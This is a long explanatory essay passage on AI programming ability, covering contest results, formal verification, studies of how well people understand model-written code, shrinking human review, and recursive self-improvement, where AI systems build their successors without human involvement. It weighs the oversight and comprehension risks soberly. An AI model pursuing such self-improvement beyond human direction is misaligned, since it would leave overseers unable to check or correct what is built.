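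A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language so that a small program, called a proof checker, can verify every step. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing these proofs suits language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. But the checker doesn't verify that the proven statement describes what the program should do. For example, it would accept a proof that `count_evens` counts the even numbers from 0 to n − 1, which is true, even though the function was meant to do something else.

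Testers often have to rely on a mix of weaker checks. On November 21, 2026, the contest site Codeforces set a problem about a two-player game, and only one of 519 contestants solved it in the two hours allowed. Each player has pieces of various sizes. On each turn, a player may pass or use a piece to strike an opposing one, which removes the smaller piece, or both if they are equal. The first player to run out of pieces loses. The program has to determine who wins if both play perfectly.

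*冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site NetEase, describes an informal test in which three models tried this problem five days later, without internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12 and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after 15 and a half. The winning contestant had spent about 39 minutes on it after finishing an easier version, but had six other problems to solve in the same contest. Claude Opus 5.5, whose tools the testers had switched off, returned only a command that would have written and run a program to check its guess.

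The testers checked the programs against a slow program that tries every move, rather than submitting them to Codeforces. They found no errors in 10,000 cases, but the slow program can handle only games with up to four pieces a side and sizes up to five. On six large games, for which the testers had no answers, the two models' programs agreed with each other. But both programs use the same rule. The player whose biggest piece is larger wins, and if the biggest pieces are equal, the player with more of them wins. The programs' agreement therefore would not reveal a mistake in the rule that showed up only in large games.

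A short argument can replace the missing answers for this part of the rule. Smaller pieces can't remove a piece of the biggest size, so if only one player has one, that player can strike with it every turn until the opponent has nothing left. If both players have pieces of that size, each trade removes one from each side, and the player who started with more keeps at least one. If they start with the same number, the programs need further rules, which this argument doesn't cover.

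### Contests against the best programmers

The next table lists the main results in order. "Heuristic" contests rank programs by score on a task with no known perfect answer, while "algorithm" contests require exact answers.

| Contest | Time allowed | AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | 10 hours | OpenAI: 1.65 trillion points | 1.81 trillion points |
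| International Olympiad in Informatics, 2025 | Two 5-hour sessions | OpenAI: sixth | First to fifth |
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | 5 hours | OpenAI: 12 of 12 problems; Google: 10 | 11 of 12 |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | Two days | OpenAI: first | Far behind |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | 7 hours | OpenAI: 8,300 points, all 5 problems | 4,300 points, 3 problems |
| International Olympiad in Informatics, 2026 | Two 5-hour sessions | Nvidia: 535.4 of 600 | 498.27 |

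AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, has the strongest human competitors of the three competitions, with finalists who are among the best programmers in the world. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat OpenAI's model in the heuristic division by about 9.5%, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). In 2026 the organisers chose a heuristic problem designed to favour people, and OpenAI's system still won easily. Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

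OpenAI's 2025 models were not good enough to enter the algorithm division. The system that won it in 2026 used a model comparable to GPT-5.6, had no internet access, and ran in a small framework that let it use more computing power on each problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that it solved problems A, B and C quickly but failed several times at D and E before solving D after about three hours and E later. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the company's systems could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

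People and the system found different problems hard. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), A and B were worth 900 points each, C was worth 1,500, and D and E were worth 2,500 each. No finalist solved C or E, so the runner-up's 4,300 points must have come from A, B and D. The system took about three hours to solve D but solved C quickly.

The ICPC World Finals are for university students, who compete in teams of three with one computer per team. A solution counts only if it passes every hidden test. In 2025 OpenAI's system received the same problem sheets as the students and sent its solutions to an official judge (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025). It could run code but not use the internet, according to Willison (2025). GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and an experimental model solved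 the last one, which no student team solved, on its ninth submission. Under the contest's rules, the eight wrong submissions would add 160 minutes to a team's time, but time only breaks ties between teams that solve the same number of problems.

Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved its ten problems in a combined 677 minutes, which would have placed it second among the student teams. The next finals were due to be held in Dubai from November 15 to 20, 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC*), but no AI results from them seem to have been published yet.

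### How Nvidia's system won

OpenAI's system finished ahead of all but five of the 330 contestants at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the same time and submission limits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). The contest is for high-school students, who work alone. Each of its six problems is worth 100 points, and a slow or partly correct program can earn partial credit.

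At the 2026 informatics Olympiad, Xu Qiwen of China had the highest score of nearly 400 contestants, 498.27 (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). Nvidia's system scored 535.4 during the contest, before the problems became public, so its training data could not have included them. The organisers did not supervise the run or include it in the official rankings.

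The way the system worked matters for what the score means. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describe five rounds for each problem:

- In each of the first four rounds, the model wrote up to 200 programs. The system picked ten that differed from one another and submitted them.
- The contest's grader returned a score for each part of the problem. The model saw the best scores so far and three of its earlier programs before it tried again.
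- In the last round, the model wrote up to 1,000 programs. It also wrote programs to generate test inputs and a script to score the results, and the system submitted the ten candidates that scored best.

That makes up to 1,800 programs for each problem, on as many as 760 high-end Nvidia chips. Running all the chips for the full ten hours would have taken 7,600 chip-hours. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the people and the system did not have equal resources.

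The search accounts for much of the score. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of Nvidia's model averaged 304 points with one program per problem and 502 after the five rounds. A gold medal required 438.3. The grader's feedback helped too. The model's score rose from 344 points after the first round to 502 after the fifth. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where the grader reports only whether a program passes, the same version's average rose from 9.0 problems solved to 9.6 in two rounds and then stopped improving. A programmer with a new problem outside a contest usually has no such grader.

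The margin over the best contestant is also smaller than it looks from a single score. Five later runs of a simpler version of the system on the 2026 problems averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the lowest-scoring run would have finished just behind Xu.

Strong results no longer need hundreds of chips. Sakana AI won an AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people with $1,300 of computing. *IOI* (2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, reports that Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra score 100% on past olympiad problems. Each test cost about $5 to $7 and took 24 to 32 minutes. Those problems have been public for some time, so the models may have seen solutions in training.

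Programming contests measure how well someone can invent an algorithm for a precisely stated problem and implement it. They require little of the comprehension that most programmers spend their time on, such as reading a large project or working out what its authors intended. A system that wins at AtCoder may still give incomplete answers about an unfamiliar codebase, as even the best agents in the *SWE Atlas* test often did.

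### Work that takes people years

A job is slow for people, rather than too hard, if more time or more colleagues would finish it. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is roughly 900 working days, or about one fix a day. Judging by that average, an engineer could have made many of the fixes, and a team of 50 might have finished in a month.

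Anthropic says such work is slow because repairing other people's bugs takes patience and because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind at once. The second reason is closer to a real limit, because even if 50 people divided the work, none of them would have all the code in mind. The drop in errors was measured, and doesn't depend on anyone reading the fixes. The four-year figure is one person's estimate, and Anthropic says nobody would otherwise have done this kind of work, so there is no human attempt to compare it with.

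Formal verification, which means mathematically proving properties of software, has a better human baseline. Verifying seL4, a kernel (the core part of an operating system), took 20 person-years. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the proof at 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. Over 20 person-years, that works out to about 435 lines of code verified per specialist per year.

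In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude found bugs and had to fix them first, because nobody can prove a property that the code doesn't have.

Writing such a proof requires understanding the program. A proof about a loop usually needs an invariant, a statement that stays true however many times the loop runs, such as the pattern that the counters of `abc310_e` follow. Someone has to find the invariant in the code before a checker can verify it. A model can guess many times until the checker accepts a proof, but each accepted proof still contains a correct reason why the code has the property.

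The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its full specification says. One of Claude's proofs, about a library for RISC-V processors, covers a much narrower property. It shows that single-threaded test programs (those that do one thing at a time) built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. The 123-fold difference therefore does not mean that Claude did 123 times as much as the seL4 team.

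Hobbyists have used AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games. A company normally sells only the finished program, which consists of machine instructions. A compiler produces these instructions from the source code and discards most of its names and comments. In the strictest form of this work, a programmer writes source code for one function, compiles it, compares the instructions with the original's, and adjusts the code until they match. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) attributes AI's success here to this automatic check against the original.

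Volunteer teams used to spend years reverse engineering a game. On October 15, 2026, decomp.dev, a site where these volunteers met, announced that it would close because AI had broken the community side of the work, 404 Media reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (2026).

Matching instructions show that the rebuilt code does exactly what the original did, bugs included, but not whether the new names are right. A variable called `jump_height` compiles to the same instructions as one called `var_3f`, so the check cannot catch a wrong guess about what a value means.

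### A faster Fourier transform

The Fourier transform takes a list of n numbers, such as samples of a sound, and calculates how strongly each of n frequencies is present. Calculating each frequency separately takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, splits the list into its even and odd positions, transforms each half, and combines the results. It splits the halves in the same way until only single numbers remain. This takes log₂ n rounds, and combining the results of each round takes about n steps, so the total is about n log₂ n steps.

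On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs slightly fewer steps than that, along with one for multiplying whole numbers, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November the company showed that the minimum for the Fourier transform is about n√(log n) operations in a standard model of computation, where each step scales earlier values and adds them. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) notes that the result has a machine-checked proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

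For a list of about a million numbers (2²⁰, so that log n is 20), the formulas give:

| Method | Formula | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Each frequency separately | n² | 1.1 trillion |
| Fast Fourier transform | n log n | 21 million |
| Best possible in this model | n√(log n) | 4.7 million |

These formulas describe how the work grows with n and ignore constant factors. If the new method needs 4.5 times as many operations as its formula gives, it only ties with the old one at this size. The advantage also grows very slowly, reaching a factor of about 6.3 for a trillion numbers. The result is a major advance in theory but may make little difference to real programs, whose speed also depends on memory and rounding errors.

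The second half of the result required a proof. Tests can show that one algorithm uses fewer operations than another, but they can't show that every possible algorithm needs at least a certain number, because they can't cover algorithms that nobody has written.

This is better evidence of ability beyond the human level than any contest result. The fast Fourier transform is one of the most widely used algorithms in computing, and for about sixty years specialists had both the time and a strong reason to improve on n log n, but failed. People might still have found the answer eventually, but they had already spent decades trying the usual remedy for slow work, which is to add more people and more time.

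### Does a checked proof explain anything?

This question came up long before language models, with the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how Georges Gonthier later turned the proof into about 60,000 lines that a checker could verify. That removed nearly all doubt that the theorem is true, but the explanation of why four colours are enough is still largely a long list of cases, each shown to work.

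Someone who has followed the argument about the Codeforces game can immediately say what would happen if a player received an extra piece of the largest size, or if striking an equal piece removed only the struck piece. A list of 10,000 correct outputs would not help with the second question, because every output assumes the old rules.

By that standard, a checked proof that no person can follow shows that a result is true without explaining it to people. The Lean proof shows that n√(log n) operations are enough for the Fourier transform. But a programmer who wants to adapt the method to a related calculation needs to know which idea saves the operations, and can't learn that from the fact that the proof passed the checker.

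A model could write an explanation of its proof, but the proof checker would not verify the explanation, and earlier sections showed how a clear explanation can be wrong. One possible test extends the round-trip test for explanations of code. A mathematician who has seen only the explanation would write a new formal proof from it, then run the checker on that proof. If the proof passed, that would be good evidence that the explanation contains the main idea, though an expert might also fill gaps that would stop other readers.

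## Do people still understand the code that models write?

Programmers usually understand code that a model wrote for them less well than code they wrote themselves. In small experiments the difference ranges from none to large, and it seems to depend on whether people question the model or just copy its answers. Companies face the same problem. At one that doubled its output with AI, the share of code changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

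### Comprehension debt

Comprehension debt, also called cognitive debt, is the gap between how well a team understands its software and how well its work requires the team to understand it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same definition. It reviews 76 blog posts, articles and similar accounts, mostly by people who work in software.

How much a team needs to understand about its code can change even when the code doesn't. Suppose a model writes `count_evens` for a team, which tests it only at n = 4 and n = 10. The tests pass, and nobody notices that the function counts from 0. While the program uses only even values of n, the team knows enough. Once somebody wants to call the function with n = 5, someone on the team has to know where the count starts, and because nobody does, the team has a debt. It wouldn't have one if even one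 programmer knew.

Programmers have always copied code and used libraries that they didn't fully understand. Tavantzis and colleagues argue that AI has changed the scale and speed at which this happens, and that gaps in understanding can build up unnoticed behind working code and passing tests. Their review covers 76 sources chosen because they discuss the problem, so it can't show how common the problem is.

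### Finding errors in your own code

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (November 2026), Oertel, Klünder and Hebig gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. Each participant solved one task alone and another with a chat model, and both solutions had to pass the researchers' tests. For the third task, participants only read the description.

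The researchers then planted errors in the code, for example by changing a number by one or reversing a condition, and asked the participants to find them. For the third task, participants looked for errors in a solution they had never seen. They had not known the study was about understanding, so they had no reason to memorise their code.

| | Written alone | Written with the model | Never seen before |
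|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent programming | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | None |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

Participants were 20% faster with code they had written themselves and found 11% more errors in it, a difference of 8.5 percentage points in the share of errors found. Each piece of code had four errors, so this is about one extra error for every three people. After adjusting for differences in task and skill, the researchers estimate that people needed 22% less time per error in their own code, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38%.

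Some of this advantage came from memory. Participants said they recognised 59% of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% for the code they wrote with the model. People forget their own code too, so the advantage might be smaller after six months.

The model saved about ten minutes of programming, but searching the code for errors took 30 seconds longer. Counting only time, a programmer would have to return to the code about 20 times to lose those ten minutes. But participants also missed more errors in this code, and the harm from an error that reaches users can far outweigh the time saved.

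Each task was small and required writing only one method (a function in Java). Three participants saw little or no difference in their understanding at this size but expected one in larger programs. The model, Qwen3-32B, was also modest. The researchers ran it on their own computers with its reasoning mode off, and in ten trial attempts it never solved one of the tasks the first time. Participants often had to read and repair its code. A stronger model would give them less reason to read the code, though the code might also be closer to what they expected.

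The right-hand column is closest to code review, because reviewers usually start with code somebody else wrote. Participants took twice as long on unseen code as on their own and still missed a third of the errors. They also marked correct code as wrong more often. The comparison is slightly uneven because the unseen code had five errors instead of four.

### Agents, new tools and beginners

A coding agent leaves even less for the programmer to do, because it edits the files itself. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a browser game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent, and the other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so those students had to write most of the game themselves.

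The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements than the chatbot users, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot user would outscore a randomly chosen agent user more than 70% of the time.

The gap appeared in questions about what the code contained and what parts of it were for, but not in questions about how the game would change if a piece of code changed. The last kind is the closest to output prediction, so the agent users may have remembered their code badly without being much worse at working out what it did.

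Both groups then had to add features without the agent, and did about equally well. Among students whose first version was equally good, agent users did worse. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the agent gave its users better code to start from, but that these students found it harder to extend because they understood it less.

Using a model can also affect how well people learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. This group did not finish significantly faster, and it scored about four points lower on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, a difference the researchers give as 17%.

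The gap was largest on questions about finding faults and smallest on questions about reading code. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is good practice for finding faults. But the experiment tested knowledge of the library, not of the programs people had just written.

Beginners have trouble understanding model-written code. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 students from a first programming course on 160 tasks that involved understanding such code, and they succeeded in 32.5% of them. Unfamiliar Python syntax and too much trust in the model were among the obstacles. The study compared the code with plain descriptions of what functions do, not with code written by people, which beginners might have found just as hard.

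*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found no major difference in understanding between students who wrote code with ChatGPT and students who wrote it without. The 21 students added a registration feature to a web application with about 250 files. To test their understanding, the researchers had them answer multiple-choice questions and sketch how the parts fit together. The students then added a similar login feature without any help.

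This is a more realistic task than writing one method, but each group had only about ten people, which gives a study about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found. Alakmeh and colleagues also argue that the averages hide differences between people. Some students used AI only to carry out a plan they understood, while others let it direct the work and were quick with it but struggled without it. These types come from the same 21 people, so a new study would have to confirm them.

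These experiments lasted a few hours at most and mostly used models that are now several generations old. They are reasonable evidence that people who let a model write their code learn less about that code, but they can't show how much a professional team forgets over years of working this way.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged changes per engineer within a year. The company reached it in the tenth month, when it was labelling about 90% of its changes as written by AI.

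| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an automated reviewer checked | 19% | 84% |

These figures suggest that the number of changes people commented on rose only slightly, from eight a month per developer to nine. Over the same period, the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose from about two a month per developer to about 14.

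Yet the share of reverts, changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The automated reviewers may have caught most of what people used to catch, or the changes that nobody reviewed may have been the safest ones.

But reverts are a weak measure of review quality. A team reverts a change only after noticing a fault, tracing it to that change and deciding that undoing the change is better than repairing it. If AI makes repairs easier, teams may repair more and revert less. The researchers estimate that AI use was associated with 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer but only 1.8 times as many changes overall. They can't tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones. However, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new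 feature.

Some faults also take much longer than two weeks to appear. A count of reverts would have missed the FFmpeg vulnerability for sixteen years. The steady revert rate suggests that widespread, obvious breakage is unlikely, but it is poor evidence about subtle faults. It also can't measure comprehension debt, because teams don't revert a correct change just because no one understands it.

Human review has held up better in public AI projects, which are closer to the work of building a successor. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations. A second person reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate barely changed over the period. The rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the results are weighted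 by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

People who run fleets of agents are an exception. Other people reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes this group made. That share was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole difference between this group and everyone else.

### Readable code still needs a reader

If models wrote clearer code, people could review more of it in the same time. Claude writes most of the new code at Anthropic, which judges that code partly by whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. Many of the company's staff, though not all, believe Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. The company expects it to be better than human code within the year.

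These are the opinions of people whose employer sells the model. A better test would have engineers extend or repair code written by people and code written by models, without knowing which was which. He and colleagues cite an experiment with some of these features, in which developers had no more trouble working on code that others had written with AI than on code written without it. This supports the view that the code is not the main problem.

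But readable code only helps a team that reads it. Anthropic predicts that once models write code as well as people, engineers will stop writing it and only review it. It warns that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of changes grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

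An Anthropic employee says that on some days everything breaks for no clear reason, "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

### Can explanations, tests or slower merging help?

Some programmers doubt that they need to understand the code. One student in the browser-game experiment asked what the point of learning it was if AI could build it. Programmers can do without understanding the code as long as the model can also repair it. Six participants in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* described getting stuck in loops, where they gave the model an error message and got new code that also failed. Better models should make this rarer, but people will have to fix the failures that models can't, which means understanding code they have never worked on.

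Another suggestion is to have the model explain its code to the reviewer, but explanations alone don't seem to be enough. The agent in the browser-game experiment summarised its edits, and its users still did worse on the questions. Model-written explanations also made no overall difference to how well programmers judged assertions, as described earlier.

People may learn more when they ask the questions themselves. Twelve of Shen and Tamkin's participants asked the assistant about concepts or had it explain the code it wrote, and the average quiz scores for their three styles of use ranged from 65% to 86%. Another 12 relied on it to write or debug their code, and the averages for their styles ranged from 24% to 39%. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, so the first group may have scored higher because they were more interested in learning.

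The browser-game experiment suggests the opposite. The six students who asked the agent to explain the project averaged 64% on the questions, the lowest of any group. The nine who told it which code elements to use averaged 74%. Students may ask for an explanation because they are already confused.

Research on learning with AI in general is mixed too. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations of concepts. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for solutions. To find out whether explanations help reviewers, researchers would need to give them to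 some reviewers at random and count the faults each reviewer finds.

Tests and proofs can replace some reading. A good set of tests would have caught many of the errors that Oertel and colleagues planted, whether or not anyone understood the code. A proof that a program can't crash with a memory error lets a reviewer stop looking for such errors. Both reduce the debt by lowering how much people need to understand.

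Tests and proofs don't help with a requirement that nobody has thought of. In the SimpleLogin example, where replies could reach the wrong user, a programmer would have to realise that two contacts can share an address before writing a test for it. Someone also has to revise the property that a proof covers when the software's purpose changes. Automated review can catch some of the bugs that tests and proofs miss, but in Anthropic's own test it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents.

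The last option is to merge code only as fast as people can review it. If the company that He and colleagues studied had kept each reviewer's workload at its old level, its merged changes would have grown about 1.5-fold instead of 3.1-fold, reducing its later output by about half.

Reviewers there did slow down when they looked closely. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month. Of the changes that received written comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before output rose, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. The company reduced overall delays by sending fewer changes through this kind of review.

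Slower approval may also improve understanding. In the browser-game experiment, the seven students who approved the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who accepted edits automatically averaged 62%. But the students who approved each file had also scored higher on a programming quiz beforehand, and their average was still below that of the chatbot users.

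The practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' review recommend keeping changes small enough to review properly and checking that someone understands each change before it is merged. At the company that doubled its output, the typical change grew from 35 to 61 lines.

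## What does building a successor take besides understanding code?

Besides an understanding of code, building a successor takes data, computing hardware, experiments, evaluation and research judgment. Research judgment means choosing which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Models do well on research tasks that a computer can score. They are getting better at choosing what to try and what to measure, but the evidence suggests they still trail good researchers. How much this gap holds them back depends on how much of AI development consists of such choices.

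### Good's argument

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine "could design even better machines" and that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Salvaggio (2026) quotes the passage in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good also called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, a line that *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) discusses in an economic analysis of the idea.

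The argument needs four claims to be true:

- People can build a machine that is better than they are at intellectual work.
- That work includes designing machines, so the machine can design a better one than people could.
- The better machine can do the same in turn.
- The improvements don't shrink too quickly from one generation to the next.

Skill with code supports part of the second claim, because an AI system consists partly of software. It provides little evidence for the fourth.

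Good's process is now called recursive self-improvement. An AI system designs and builds its successor, which then does the same. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark describes a future in which each version of Claude builds the next without human involvement. The process doesn't require a machine that is better at everything or a program that rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes Good's idea as a feedback process that can include people, automated tests and hardware, as long as the improvements from one cycle help to produce the next.

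The fourth claim depends on how each gain in ability compares with the one before. Suppose the first machine-built successor gains 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later gain is r times the previous one. If r is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20. If r is 1.2, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and they double about every four generations. Good assumes something like the second case when he writes "unquestionably".

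*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a mathematical model of what decides between such cases. A more capable system makes research more productive, but some of that benefit is lost before it reaches the next system, and the next improvement is harder to find. Gains in ability also take time to speed up research. Experiments have not settled which effect is stronger. In a survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) found systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but no proof that improvement reliably accelerates.

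### What goes into a frontier model

Developers make a language model by running training software over enormous amounts of text on thousands of chips. They then train it further on tasks and examples of good answers. Before the main run, they try out changes on smaller models, and afterwards they test what the new model can do. Skill with code helps at every stage, but not equally:

| Ingredient | The work | What skill with code contributes |
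|---|---|---|
| Training software | Write the programs that adjust the model, and make them fast | Nearly everything |
| Data | Collect and filter text, and create practice tasks | Programs that do the filtering, but not knowledge of which examples will teach the most |
| Computing hardware | Obtain chips and power | More work from each chip, but no extra chips |
| Experiments | Test changes on smaller models | Quick set-up, but the runs still take time |
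| Evaluation | Find out what the model can do and how it behaves | Working tests, but not the choice of what to measure |
| Direction | Decide which problems to work on and when to stop | Little |

Models already help with most of this. In *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, Pickering (2026) says they generate training data, rank and filter answers, write and debug training code, and look for weaknesses in other models. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that OpenAI has called one of its coding models, GPT-5.3-Codex, "instrumental in creating itself". Pickering, a sceptic, argues that this is assistance, not self-improvement, because people still choose the objectives and check the data. That fairly describes the present, but it doesn't show that people will always have to do those parts.

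Code is also only one of the things a system could improve. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) distinguishes improvement through code and designs from improvement through better data and through many agents that specialise and divide the work.

Experiments are easiest to automate when they are small and produce a numerical result. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a program run 700 experiments overnight on his own training code. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a similar task, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, largely because of a strong result on this one. It still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

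In these cases a person had already decided that training speed was worth improving. A researcher named Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. Yang said a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, and would work out the smaller tasks itself.

### Why the training code doesn't reveal the model

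This function trains a model that contains a single learned number, `w`:

```python
def train(examples):
    w = 0.0
    for step in range(100):
        for x, y in examples:
            error = w * x - y
            w -= 0.1 * error * x
    return w
```

Each example consists of an input, `x`, and the answer that the model should give, `y`. The model's own answer is `w * x`. After each example, the function moves `w` a little in the direction that reduces the error. The table shows `w` after each pass through two different sets of examples:

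| Examples | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 | 0.92 | 1.42 | 1.69 | 2.00 |
| 1 → 3 and 2 → 6 | 1.38 | 2.13 | 2.53 | 3.00 |

The same code can produce a model that doubles numbers or one that triples them, depending on the training examples. Someone who understands every line of `train` can't predict which model it will return without seeing those examples.

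The core of a real training program is longer but also readable. Karpathy's nanoGPT, a public program for training small language models, has about 600 lines, and its standard model has about 124 million learned numbers. Frontier developers need far more code, mainly to spread the work over many chips and recover when some of them fail, but engineers can read that too. The learned numbers, called weights or parameters, are much harder to read. At one per second, reading the 32 billion in Meta's Code World Model, described earlier, would take about a thousand years. Most of them would mean nothing to the reader, because a model's behaviour comes from huge numbers of weights acting together. Researchers can work out what some parts of a model do, but nobody can tell from the weights how the whole model will behave.

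A reader of `train` who has the examples can see that `w` will end up at 2 without working through the hundred passes, just as a reader of `abc310_e` could find its output without following 1,002 steps. Nobody knows such a shortcut for a language model. Developers can often estimate from smaller runs how well a large model will predict text on average, but that average doesn't show whether the model will find a fault like the one in FFmpeg or follow an instruction it has reason to ignore. A perfect reader with the code, all the data and the random choices could in principle trace the whole training run, but that would mean doing the training.

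Reading the code well is still valuable. If `-=` in the last line of the loop were `+=`, each step would increase the error and `w` would grow without limit. A good reader would notice this before anyone paid for the run. But reading the code can only show that the training process does what its designers intended. To learn what the process produced, they have to test the finished model, so evaluation is a separate skill.

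### Five levels of autonomy

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, including some from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that one of their motives is the rising cost of developing more advanced models. The roadmap ranks systems by which decisions about improvement they make themselves. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the levels. The examples in the table are invented and concern a model that makes mistakes when tracing long program runs.

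| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed | People decide to train the model on records of long runs, and it prepares them |
| 2 | Finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them | The model notices the mistakes and proposes the training |
| 3 and 4 | Decides what to learn next and how to adapt once in use | The model plans its own lessons and adjusts to the programs its users have |
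| 5 | Redesigns the process of improvement | The model replaces the method it uses to find weaknesses and test fixes |

The researchers placed 491 existing papers on this scale. About three-quarters were at Levels 1 and 2, and about 29 (5.9%) were at Level 5. A small program that changes its own improvement method can count as Level 5, and none of these papers produced an AI system that builds its successor. Sustained gains from one generation of models to the next remain an open problem.

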